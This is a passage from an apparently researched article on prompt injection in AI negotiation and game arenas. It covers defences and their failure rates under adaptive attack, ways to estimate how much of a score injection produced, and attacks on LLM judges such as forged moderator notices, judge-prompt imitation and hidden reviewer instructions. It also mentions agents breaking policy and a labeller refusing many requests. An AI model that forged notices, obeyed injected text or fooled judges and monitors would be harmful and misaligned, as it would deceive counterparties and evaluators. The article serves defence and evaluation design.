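For GPT-5, the converter alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction, bringing the rate down to 1.1%. Attempts to extract private information, which resemble attempts to learn an opponent's limit, were harder to stop. They succeeded 88.5% of the time against an unprotected GPT-5 and 20.7% of the time with the converter alone. Blurring the private data as well reduced this to 7.8%. A negotiator can't blur its own limit in the same way, because it needs the exact number to decide which offers to accept.

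About three-quarters of the manipulation attempts that still succeeded used valid fields, mostly to sell insurance that the user didn't need. False data passes through the converter just as easily. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the converter may make fraud harder to notice, because it removes pushy language that the assistant could have treated as a warning sign.

Typed fields come close to separating deception from injection. If the 40/60 game has a field for the seller's cost, the seller can enter 57 when the true figure is 40, and the buyer may believe it. But the seller can't enter an order or a forged notice, and it can't claim that the organisers have raised the buyer's valuation unless there is a field for that. The designer also has to decide in advance what honest players may say, so a seller can't make a good argument that nobody anticipated.

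Some systems give offers a fixed structure. *LLM-X* (2026), a proposed exchange for personal agents, uses fixed formats for offers, acceptances and rejections, and checks them at a gateway before delivery. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, puts prices and messages in separate fields. Its opponent is a fixed program that sets its price and decision before another component writes the accompanying message, so the wording of that message can't affect either.

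Such designs also need a rule for replies that the harness can't read. In *TERMS-Bench*, the harness accepts the standing offer if it is at least as good for the agent as walking away, and otherwise offers the agent's reservation price. This rule is harmless against a fixed program, but between two live agents it would reward sabotage. Suppose the buyer's reservation price is 60. A seller could propose 59 and send a message that makes the buyer's model produce gibberish, and the harness would accept the 59. If the seller had proposed 65, the harness would offer 60 on the buyer's behalf.

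### Marking the opponent's text

The easiest measure is to leave the untrusted text in place and tell the model not to obey it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to help the model distinguish that text from the rest of its input. The simplest puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character. The third method encodes the text in a format such as base64, which represents data as letters and digits, and the model has to decode it as it reads.

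"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" tested three ways to mark a document as untrusted: putting symbols around it, inserting a symbol between its words (datamarking), and encoding its text, for example in base64. Models had to summarise or answer questions about 1,000 documents containing a hidden instruction to print a single keyword. With GPT-3.5, putting symbols around the document roughly halved the attack's success rate of about 60% on one task. Datamarking cut a rate of about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding brought the rate to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding greatly lowered GPT-3.5's scores on such tests but hardly affected GPT-4's. These models are several generations old, and the attack was very simple.

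*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes spotlighting's success mainly to the way the inserted marks changed how the attack text was split into tokens, which made the model less likely to react to it. If so, the model may have learned little about who wrote the text. An attack that still works when split this way would get past the defense.

Marking suits an arena because it leaves arguments, bluffs and pleas almost intact. However, the usual warning tells the agent to ignore every instruction in the marked text, so the agent may refuse a normal request such as "please make me an offer". The warning should instead say that the text comes from the opponent, who has no authority over the agent, and that the agent may grant a request when doing so serves its own goal. The harness should also delete its own marking symbols from incoming messages, as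 Hines and colleagues advise, or an opponent could write the closing symbol and continue outside the marked area.

### Blocking or deleting suspicious text

A classifier checks each message for injections, and the harness can block the whole message if the classifier finds one. Most classifiers that researchers have tested are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a model trained to delete only the injected part and pass on the rest.

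Both depend on telling an injection from ordinary content, which is hard when the injection asks for something a negotiator might reasonably request, as Inject+Voss's did. A filter that removes such requests also blocks legitimate negotiation, while one that allows them has to rely on the official-looking text around them, which the attacker can change.

When injections are rare, a filter can block more honest messages than injections. Suppose 10 messages in 1,000 contain an injection, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly blocks 2% of the others. It will block 9 injections and about 20 honest messages. An agent that writes forcefully or cites the rules of the game will probably have more honest messages blocked than one that writes casually, and may drop in the ranking without having cheated.

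### Limiting length and characters

No comparable before-and-after figures exist for length limits in an arena. The AGI-thon allowed 200 words per message, which left plenty of room for forged moderator notices. A much lower limit would make elaborate forgeries harder, but an order can be very short. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known automated attack that searches for a string of only 20 tokens to add to a prompt.

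Short message limits also hurt honest players, especially those negotiating over several issues. A seller arguing over a single price can make its case in a sentence, but two agents negotiating an employment contract may need to explain which issues matter most to them to find trades that benefit both.

Restrictions on characters are more useful against one attack, the forged notice that copies the harness's formatting. The harness can delete the symbols and labels it uses for that formatting from everything players write. This barely affects honest players, who rarely need those symbols. It does not stop a forgery that sounds official without copying the formatting.

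### Sending official notices by another route

A forged notice works only if the target can't tell who sent it. The harness always has that information, but the sender can become unclear to the target when the harness turns its log into a prompt and puts the moderator's words next to the players'. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, recommends labelling the origin of messages between agents as a basic requirement.

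An arena could put official notices in the system message and keep all player text elsewhere, always labelled with the sender's name. It could also tell agents at the start that official news never arrives through the chat. The strongest version would give agents a function that fetches the official record, so that code rather than the model's judgement determines whether an announcement is real. In the five-player Werewolf example, a villager's agent could look up the supposed cancellation of the Seer's result and find no such notice.

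This would restrict legitimate play very little. A player can still lie about what the moderator said, as Team 14's bot did, but only under its own name. The measure doesn't stop plain orders, false costs or pleading. If the route is only a label in the prompt, the measure also depends on the model following that label. Nasr and colleagues attacked two models trained to keep instructions separate from data, and their attacks often succeeded by imitating system-level text.

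### Separating the reader from the decision

All the measures that leave text in the prompt are vulnerable because the same model reads the opponent's words and chooses the move. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits these jobs. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan using only the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. A program then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a policy. On AgentDojo, a test of tool-using assistants, this stopped nearly all injections with comparable task performance.

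The split alone isn't enough because, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an attacker who can't change the plan can still change the data that goes into it, for example by supplying a different address for a payment. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the guarantee for such systems. If a value is labeled "trusted", changing the untrusted data can't have changed that value.

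A buyer in the 40/60 game could use the same design. Before the seller writes anything, the planner produces a short program: open at 45, raise the offer by 3 each round, accept any price at or below the next planned offer, and never go above 57. The reader only extracts the price from each of the seller's messages. If the seller orders the buyer to reveal its maximum, the order reaches only the reader, which isn't given the maximum and can return only a price.

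Negotiation limits the guarantee, though, because the buyer's decision has to depend on the seller's offer, which is untrusted data. The design protects the buyer's instructions and secrets, but it can't protect the buyer from skilful offers, and arguably shouldn't.

This design also removes most of the conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that such designs suit tasks where a simple request settles the actions in advance, and fit poorly with open dialogue, where an agent must respond to what it learns. The planner could revise its program each round using the values that the reader extracts, but its decisions would then depend on the quality of those values. In Werewolf, the reader would have to report who accused whom and how convincingly. An opponent could fool the reader into reporting that a werewolf had a solid alibi, and the planner would then follow its own strategy correctly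 but with false information.

### What attackers do once they adapt

Most published defences look effective against a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or revises to beat a particular defence. Some attacks came from automated searches that proposed a message, scored the result and tried again, and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The results below are mostly from AgentDojo, and none are from arenas.

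| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Marks text by source, or repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95%, from as low as 1% with fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%, from 2% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
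| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and compares the actions it takes | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

Many successful messages presented the harmful action as a company policy or a required step in the user's own task, so they did not look like attacks. Catching them would have meant also blocking a lot more of the harmless text. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every case.

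Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search against the classifiers used the classifier's rating of how suspicious each message was. Entrants in an arena usually know less. But *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. An entrant who can read the results of practice matches is in a similar position.

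Suppose a filter lets through only 2% of the wordings that an attacker might try, and treat the attempts as independent. An entrant who tries 100 wordings has a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

of finding at least one that works. The entrant can then use it in every match, because every opponent sits behind the same filter. The 2% describes a random attempt, while the tournament will contain the attempts that survived practice.

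Entrants already refine their agents in this way for legitimate reasons. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent for an arena of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. During play, its developers scored its results every few hours and released changes. They once ran several copies in the arena for 45 hours, each with one part of its strategy altered, to see which changes helped. Someone could use the same procedure to find a message that gets past the filter.

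An organiser who relies on a classifier should expect it to become less effective during a competition as attackers practise. Hiding the classifier's scores and freezing prompts before the final would slow them down. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against careless or opportunistic attacks. Restricting the channel should work for longer, because even practised attackers can't send a sentence through a field that holds only a number.

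### One price game with three channels

In the 40/60 game, these choices affect what a score means. With free chat, the seller can use all five kinds of message. Honest argument may lead to a price of 50, lying about costs or stealing the buyer's limit may lead to 59, and forging a notice may lead to 75.

Now suppose a classifier deletes anything that looks like an order or an official notice. The forged notice disappears, and the seller wastes a turn. On its next turn, the seller writes under its own name that the organisers have raised the buyer's valuation by 20 this round. This message contains no order and doesn't impersonate anyone, so it may well pass, and a buyer that believes it will still pay 75. The false claim about cost also passes. If the classifier also deletes questions about the other side's limit, it will hamper honest buyers who want to know what the seller needs.

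If the agents can exchange only numbers, they can't send any of these messages, but the seller can still get 59. Suppose it opens at 63 and comes down by 1 each time, while the buyer opens at 47 and goes up by 3. After four offers each, the seller is at 60 and the buyer at 56. The seller then offers 59, which is what the buyer was about to propose, and the buyer accepts. The seller gains 19 because it conceded more slowly. Anyone reading the record can see this, since the agents exchange nothing but offers.

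| Channel | What can produce a price of 59 | What the score can reflect | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | Patience, persuasion, a lie about costs or a stolen limit | Every bargaining skill, plus injecting and resisting injection | Which of these produced the result, without the transcript |
| Filtered chat | The same, if the wording passes the filter | Most bargaining skills, plus skill at writing around the filter | How an agent would handle the messages that the filter removed |
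| Numbers only | The pattern of offers | Opening offers, timing of concessions and inference from the other side's offers | Persuasion, rapport, lying in words and spotting such lies |

A numbers-only channel works well for comparing bargaining strategies, but its results are a poor guide to how an agent will handle real suppliers, who write emails. An arena meant to measure persuasion has to let agents write freely in some form, and so has to accept some risk of injection.

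### Why the ranking may change without any injection

Agents differ in how much they depend on words, so a new channel helps some and hurts others. The experiment that removed messages in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows this clearly. These are five of its nine models:

| Model | Buyer's share of the gain, with messages | Numbers only | Gain captured by the pair, with messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
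| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% |

When the messages are removed, Qwen3-32B falls from sixth to eighth of the nine models in the ranking by gain captured per pair, and GPT-4o-mini rises from eighth to second in the ranking by buyer's share. GPT-4o-mini was playing both sides, so its rise means that its sellers had been using language to get better prices and lost that advantage, not that it became a better negotiator. The average over all nine models hides this almost completely, because the buyer's share moves only from 53.5% to 54.8%.

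Similar differences appear between whole games. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 social games, some with free conversation and some with none. The models' ranking in hidden-role games was close to their overall ranking, but simple strategic games, economic games and bluffing games each produced a different order. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games. The games differ in much more than their channels, so the result can't isolate the effect of language, but it does suggest that an arena that removes conversation partly tests a different ability.

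Even small technical settings can change which model ranks higher. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication of an earlier negotiation benchmark, found that the effect of a given prompt setup varied between models, and warned that changing the setup could reverse the ranking of two models. Filters can also affect agents unequally. Encoding the opponent's text would have handicapped GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 in any game that required careful reading, and a classifier with many false alarms would handicap whichever agent argued most forcefully. A change in an arena's ranking after it adds a filter is therefore not, by itself, evidence that any agent had been winning by injection.

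## How can an arena tell how much of a score came from injection?

An arena has to estimate what the same agent would have scored without injection. It can label transcripts, marking which agents sent injected orders or forged notices and which targets obeyed, to measure how often injection happened. It can replay a match from just before a suspect message, with the message removed, to test whether that message changed the match. It can also run the same pairings once with an open channel and once with a cleaned one to estimate the effect on the whole score.

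### Loss-making deals

In a negotiation arena, the final price is the easiest thing to check. If the buyer in the 40/60 game pays 75, a program can detect the loss by comparing that price with the buyer's reservation price of 60, without reading the conversation. But models also make such deals when nobody attacks them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side. The nine models made 138 loss-making deals in all, and in 109 of them the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

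The rate depends on the game as well as the model. Buyers in that study had to estimate their profit from uncertain demand. In *TERMS-Bench*, an agent only has to compare a price with a fixed limit. Breaking that limit is one kind of critical violation, and GPT-4o-mini committed no critical violations in 1,800 negotiations. The worst of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, committed one in about 2% of its negotiations.

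A leaked price limit doesn't prove injection. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), older models bought and sold electronics, vehicles and houses. Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite an instruction not to, and some then paid more than the list price.

An arena should therefore measure how often each model makes bad deals against opponents that don't inject. Suppose opponents inject in 2% of matches, and a target accepts a loss in 60% of those. If the target's model also accepts a loss in 0.6% of ordinary matches, the probability that a given loss came from a match with injection is

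$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.006} \approx 67\%.$$

If the model accepts a loss in 19.2% of ordinary matches, the probability falls to 6%. These two rates are the averages for the middle and weakest groups of models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, so the strength of an accepted loss as evidence of injection can vary widely between models.

Normal prices don't rule out injection, because a seller that steals the buyer's limit and closes at 59 never triggers the check.

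### Labelling transcripts

A labeller, whether a person or a model, should answer three questions separately: whether the opponent sent an injected order or forged notice, whether the target obeyed it, and whether the score still reflects the ability the arena is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) uses a similar scheme for agents that exploit flaws in benchmarks. Separate answers prevent a labeller from treating every attempt as a success. For example, a player in the werewolf role may forge a notice that everyone ignores and then win by ordinary lying.

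The wording of the labelling model's instructions also affects the result. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, tells its labelling model to call an agent compromised if there is any sign that it followed injected instructions, even partially. This rule makes sense in a security test, where missing an attack is a serious error. In an arena it would exaggerate the effect of injection, because a buyer that answers a forged request with false numbers has partly complied but may have lost nothing.

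Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how misleading a final score can be. They read the records of 13 models on an airline customer service test and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on this measure, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often.

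Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a model's labels against human ones, using transcripts that were not used to write the labelling instructions. The sample should include transcripts that the model did not flag. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a manual check of a sample of flagged records, which shows how many flags were correct but not how many cases the labeller missed. An arena can also test for misses by planting forged notices in clean transcripts and counting how many the labeller finds. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that edits transcripts in this way, and *AgentDrift* (2026) provides step-by-step labelled records of hijacked agents.

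An agent's private reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it obeyed an injection. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied banking tasks in which agents sometimes followed an injection and sometimes resisted it. Agents discussed the injection early in their reasoning in most of the runs where they followed it, but also in nearly half of those where they resisted. In another run, the first half of the reasoning mentioned neither the injection nor a password, and the agent then followed the injection by changing the account password. All six models that read this first half rated the danger close to zero. A labeller that sees the final action will notice a changed password, but in a negotiation the action may be only a concession, which looks the same whether the buyer obeyed an order or found an argument convincing.

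Labels also can't establish that injection caused a win. If an agent wins 70% of the matches in which it injects and 50% of the others, it may inject more often when it is already ahead. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Chinese-language Werewolf, warns of a similar problem with links between speech and winning, because a werewolf that survives longer has different things to say. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment.

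### Replaying the match

Replay is such an experiment. The harness restores the match to the point just before the suspect message, then plays it on many times with the message and many times without it. The effect of the message in that match is

$$\Delta = P(\text{win} \mid \text{message kept}) - P(\text{win} \mid \text{message removed}).$$

A single replay proves little because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Jia and colleagues reran tasks from the step where an agent first read an injection. When agents reasoned before acting, two runs of the same task differed up to 35% of the time in whether the attack succeeded. In three of the four sets of tasks, it took between 3 and 11 runs per task to identify Qwen3-8B's more likely outcome with 90% probability. In the Werewolf replays of Li and colleagues, one vote in seven changed even when nobody had altered anything.

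Editing the conversation may itself affect the target. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) controls for this with a sham edit, which rewrites the context but keeps its content. The statement of interest appeared with a probability of 0.958 in ordinary replays, 0.960 after a sham edit and 0.021 after the researchers removed the messages that supported it. Since the sham edit had almost no effect, the drop came from removing the content.

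The choice of replacement text also matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from elsewhere, into a model's reasoning changed its decisions much less than having the model generate new sentences at that point. The experiment concerned reasoning, not messages from an opponent, but it suggests that replacing a message with a blank or a stock phrase could give a misleading result. An arena could instead have the attacker's agent regenerate the message until it contains no injection.

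The arena's operators must also decide what to do with everything said after the removed message. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one of a model's replies with a neutral placeholder, keeps the user's later messages as recorded and regenerates only the model's side. In the 40/60 game, if the seller used a forged notice to learn the limit of 60 and then demanded 59, this method would remove the notice but keep the demand that resulted from it. Both agents therefore have to continue live from the restored point, which is impossible if entrants keep their agents on their own computers.

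An arena could also wrongly conclude that a repeated forged notice had no effect if it deletes only one copy. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, found a similar problem in recorded Among Us games where players had voted against innocent crewmates. Reruns with the full record reproduced the original vote 89% of the time, and removing a selected group of messages and notes reduced this to 39%. Where several items supported the same vote, removing only the most important one still left the rate at 99%.

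Chidichimo's method also disrupted good decisions. Votes against real impostors fell from 92% to 54% without the information behind them. Replay shows that a result depended on a message, but a result can also depend on an honest accusation, so someone still has to determine whether the message was an injection.

### Running the same pairings with two channels

Replay is expensive and explains one match at a time. To estimate the effect on a whole score, an arena can have the suspected injector play the same opponents through an open channel and a cleaned one. Cleaning may also remove honest persuasion, so the arena needs a comparison group of agents that don't inject. If $W$ is a win rate, $S$ the suspected injector and $C$ the comparison group, the estimate is

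$$I = (W_S^{\text{open}} - W_S^{\text{clean}}) - (W_C^{\text{open}} - W_C^{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose cleaning lowers the suspected injector's win rate by 11 points, from 62% to 51%, and the comparison group's by 4 points, from 54% to 50%. The arena attributes the 7-point difference to injection.

This assumes that cleaning removes the same amount of honest persuasion from both groups, which is doubtful. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, removing all messages raised the buyer's share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5-mini but lowered it for two of the Gemini models. Ordinary talk can also change a score by more than 7 points. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a game of conquest with negotiated deals, telling an agent to bargain harder raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive raised it to 32.7%. If the suspected injector is also an unusually good liar, and the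 filter removes many of its lies, the estimate will count their effect as injection. However, attacks that get past the filter still contribute to the 51%, which makes the estimate too low.

A better comparison is the suspected agent playing through the open channel with the injection removed from its prompt. This leaves its tone, bargaining style and lies largely intact. However, the arena needs access to the prompt, and the comparison works only if the injection came from the prompt rather than being generated by the model unprompted.

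The comparison group also shouldn't play against the injector, because cleaning lets it win some games it would otherwise have lost to injection. Suppose a tenth of its games are against the injector, and cleaning raises its win rate in those games from 38% to 49%. Its overall drop shrinks from 4 points to 2.5, and the estimate of injection's contribution rises from 7 points to 8.5, although injection has become no more effective. Having both groups play the same fixed set of other opponents avoids this.

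The estimate needs a lot of games. With 1,000 independent games behind each of the four win rates, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points, so the confidence interval around an estimate of 7 points would barely exclude zero. Reducing the margin to ±2 points takes about 9,400 games per win rate.

### Why the rating depends on the opponents

Many arenas publish Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. If an agent leads its opponent by $D$ points, its expected win rate is

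$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and more points move when the result is unexpected. Over many games, the ratings settle where their predictions best fit the results.

Consider an agent that wins half its games by ordinary play against ten opponents with equal ratings. Four of them are vulnerable to its injection, which wins outright in 60% of games against them. The agent wins half of the other 40%, so its win rate against a vulnerable opponent is

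$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%.$$

Across all ten opponents, it wins

$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 62\%,$$

which is worth about 85 Elo points over the pool. The same agent with the same attack would get very different ratings in other pools:

| Vulnerable opponents | Win rate | Lead over the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 of 10 | 56% | 42 points |
| 4 of 10 | 62% | 85 points |
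| 7 of 10 | 71% | 156 points |
| 10 of 10 | 80% | 241 points |

An organiser could therefore raise or lower the agent's rating by adding or retiring older models. Injection also distorts the ratings of agents that never inject. If a vulnerable opponent plays a tenth of its games against the injector and wins half of its other games, its overall win rate is 47%. Its rating is then about 20 points below that of an equally skilled agent that resists injection.

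Results for each pairing show differences between opponents that a single rating hides. A lead of 85 points predicts a 62% win rate against every opponent, but this agent wins 80% of its games against four of them and 50% against the other six. This pattern is a good reason to read the transcripts of the games against those four, although ordinary differences in playing style can also produce it.

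Negotiation results also depend heavily on the opponent when there is no injection. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) analysed 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for money and wasn't allowed to deceive it. Which agent held the money explained about half the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked for it explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. The holders had instructions to keep as much as possible, so part of their influence may reflect how strictly each model followed its instructions.

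Even changing a model's settings can move it between the vulnerable and resistant groups. In Jia and colleagues' banking tasks, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B from 6% to 51%, but lowered it against Qwen3-8B from 60% to 38%. Reproducing a pool's ratings therefore requires knowing the models' settings as well as their names.

### When the judge reads the same text

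An arena with thousands of transcripts will probably use a language model to label them. Kirgis and colleagues defend this by arguing that finding one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. Their argument is weaker in an arena, where an agent may have written part of the transcript to mislead whoever reads it.

Some arenas also let a model decide the result. In Zhu and colleagues' sales, GPT-4o read the conversation to extract the current price and decide whether the buyer had accepted it. A seller in such an arena could address a forged notice to GPT-4o and might get credit for a sale the buyer never agreed to.

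In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a judge could be tricked into favoring a model that gave the same answer to every request. They submitted this "null model" to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. Answers that praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, and a bare order to pick the null model did no better. They then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It appeared to end early, told the judge to disregard the real answers, and supplied a fake request with two empty answers. The judge usually picked the first of two equal answers, and the layout made that choice count as a win for the null model.

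This answer won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, and 86.5% with a prefix found by automated search. The best verified real model won 57.5%. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, slightly above the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, clearly above the best verified model there. The judge is now several generations old, but the comparison is still useful because the forgery succeeded when persuasion and a plain order failed.

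Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test of 12 models against 15 attacks in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. In another test, the success rate of attacks on the judge's system prompt was on average 15 points higher than that of attacks in the text being judged. An arena opponent can normally write only the text being judged, so it should have the harder task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that filters recognise injected commands by their wording, while detecting manipulated content requires comparing the verdicts of several models. This comparison will help less if the models share the same weakness.

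People have already tried injection on AI reviewers of research papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that an audit in July 2025 found 18 preprints with hidden instructions, often in white or microscopic text, that asked an AI reviewer for a favourable assessment or particular comments. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested a fixed instruction and instructions that an attacking model kept improving against a stand-in reviewer until the paper scored 10. Both kinds raised scores, but the improved instructions did so more reliably.

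Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) gives a success rate of 98.6% across different models, but it also reports that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that some AI reviewers are highly vulnerable and others much more resistant. It also describes abstracts that raised scores after being reworded with no change in meaning. A search for hidden commands would not detect this rewording.

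A seller in an arena could similarly add a note for any later auditor, claiming that the organisers had approved its message. An arena should therefore use ordinary code to check what it can, such as whether a claimed announcement exists, before a model reads anything. When testing the labeller, the arena should include planted messages that address the labeller directly and have people read a random sample of matches.

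The arena should also count how often the model that labels its transcripts refuses. When Chidichimo asked Claude Fable 5.1 to predict violations from agents' conversations, the model refused 649 of 4,200 requests. If a labeller refuses mostly on hostile transcripts and the arena drops those matches, the reported injection rate will be too low.

### What an arena should publish

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if they have the right records:

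- For every turn, the arena should publish the opponent's original text and name, the exact prompt that the target's model received, the model's raw reply, and the move that the harness extracted from it.
- For every pairing, it should give results by role as well as the overall rating, with the date, model version, reasoning setting and harness version.
- For the labels, it should publish the instructions, the labelling model, the number of refusals, and the rates of false alarms and misses that human readers found.
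- For the paired runs, it should publish all four win rates with their margins of error, the cleaning code, and the reasons for choosing the comparison agents.
- For negotiations, it should report how often each model accepts a loss when nobody injects.

Kirgis and colleagues note that some benchmarks already publish such records, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which test agents that write code and use computers. But in an arena, publishing everything would expose entrants' private prompts and working attacks. For sensitive records, Kirgis and colleagues recommend redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators. An arena could publish the statistics and share the hostile messages only with approved researchers.

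Replay requires the original models as well as the transcripts, and companies change or withdraw the models behind their public interfaces. An arena should therefore run its replays soon after the matches and include some opponents whose weights anyone can download. Researchers could then rerun at least those pairings years later with the same models and settings.

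## Should a win by injection count as strategic skill?

If these tests show that injection added 7 points to an agent's win rate, an arena's organisers still have to decide whether to leave those points in the ranking. Vaccaro and colleagues let Inject+Voss keep its first place for value claimed, while Nadkarni and colleagues removed the injecting agents from their Werewolf games before calculating any win rates.

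Much of the disagreement comes from the word "skill". An agent that wins with a forged notice has shown that it can win under those rules against those opponents. Whether it has shown strategic skill depends on what the arena's organizers say the score measures. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The same win could be good evidence of skill in a contest to extract as much money as possible from other agents, but poor evidence in a contest to find the best negotiator.

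### What the rules allow

The simplest argument for counting a win by injection as strategic skill is that it broke no rule. The Werewolf AGI-thon is the clearest case, because its rules explicitly let entrants impersonate the moderator. An entrant who did so played fairly, and disqualifying them would have been wrong.

It is less clear whether the MIT contest allowed injection. Vaccaro and colleagues say they warned entrants not to tailor their prompts too closely to the practice scenarios, but their account of the procedure mentions no rule for or against injection. Game Arena has a filter for inappropriate language, but that doesn't establish whether injection is allowed there.

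Contests about injection itself have much more precise rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each scenario had one marked place where the attacker could insert text, such as the body of an email, and a named harmful action that the attack had to cause. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened.

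The best reply to the argument from the rules is that rules determine who deserves the prize, but not which skill a win demonstrates. If a spelling contest allowed dictionaries, the winner would deserve to win, but the scores would be poor evidence of who can spell. The argument is even weaker when the rules don't mention a tactic. The MIT organisers hadn't planned for injection, so nobody had decided that the contest should measure it.

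### Acting for a client

If a forged notice persuades a company's purchasing agent to overpay for parts, the company loses money no matter how the notice is classified. A ranking that ignored such losses would overrate agents that are easily deceived. NegoMate, the overall winner in an early version of the MIT results, hid its analysis from opponents. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, so its caution doesn't seem to have prevented many deals.

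This is a good argument for counting resistance to injection as strategic skill, but a weak one for counting injection itself. A client who wants an agent that ignores forged notices may not want one that sends them, because a supplier who discovers the forgery might stop trading or sue.

An arena can measure resistance to injection without rewarding attacks. It can supply its own hostile opponents, as Shi and colleagues did with their 50 buyers, and score each entrant on how well it holds up against them. Someone who favours counting both skills could object that a match can't separate them, because what the gullible buyer loses goes to the seller, but this is a problem only if the attackers are also being ranked.

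### Hostile messages outside arenas

The client's interest matters more because some deployed agents do meet such messages. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents and 12 million comments on the site. The agents also work as personal assistants and coding agents, so an instruction picked up on Moltbook could affect an agent's work for its owner, particularly if the agent keeps notes.

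*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed Moltbook's checks for agents and ran large campaigns of spam and embedded injections. It also argues that agents on the site mostly act within configuration files written by a human operator, who can configure an agent to manipulate others. A hostile post there may therefore reveal more about the operator than about the model. Credit is a similar problem in the MIT contest, where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any cleverness in the forged message came from the person who wrote it.

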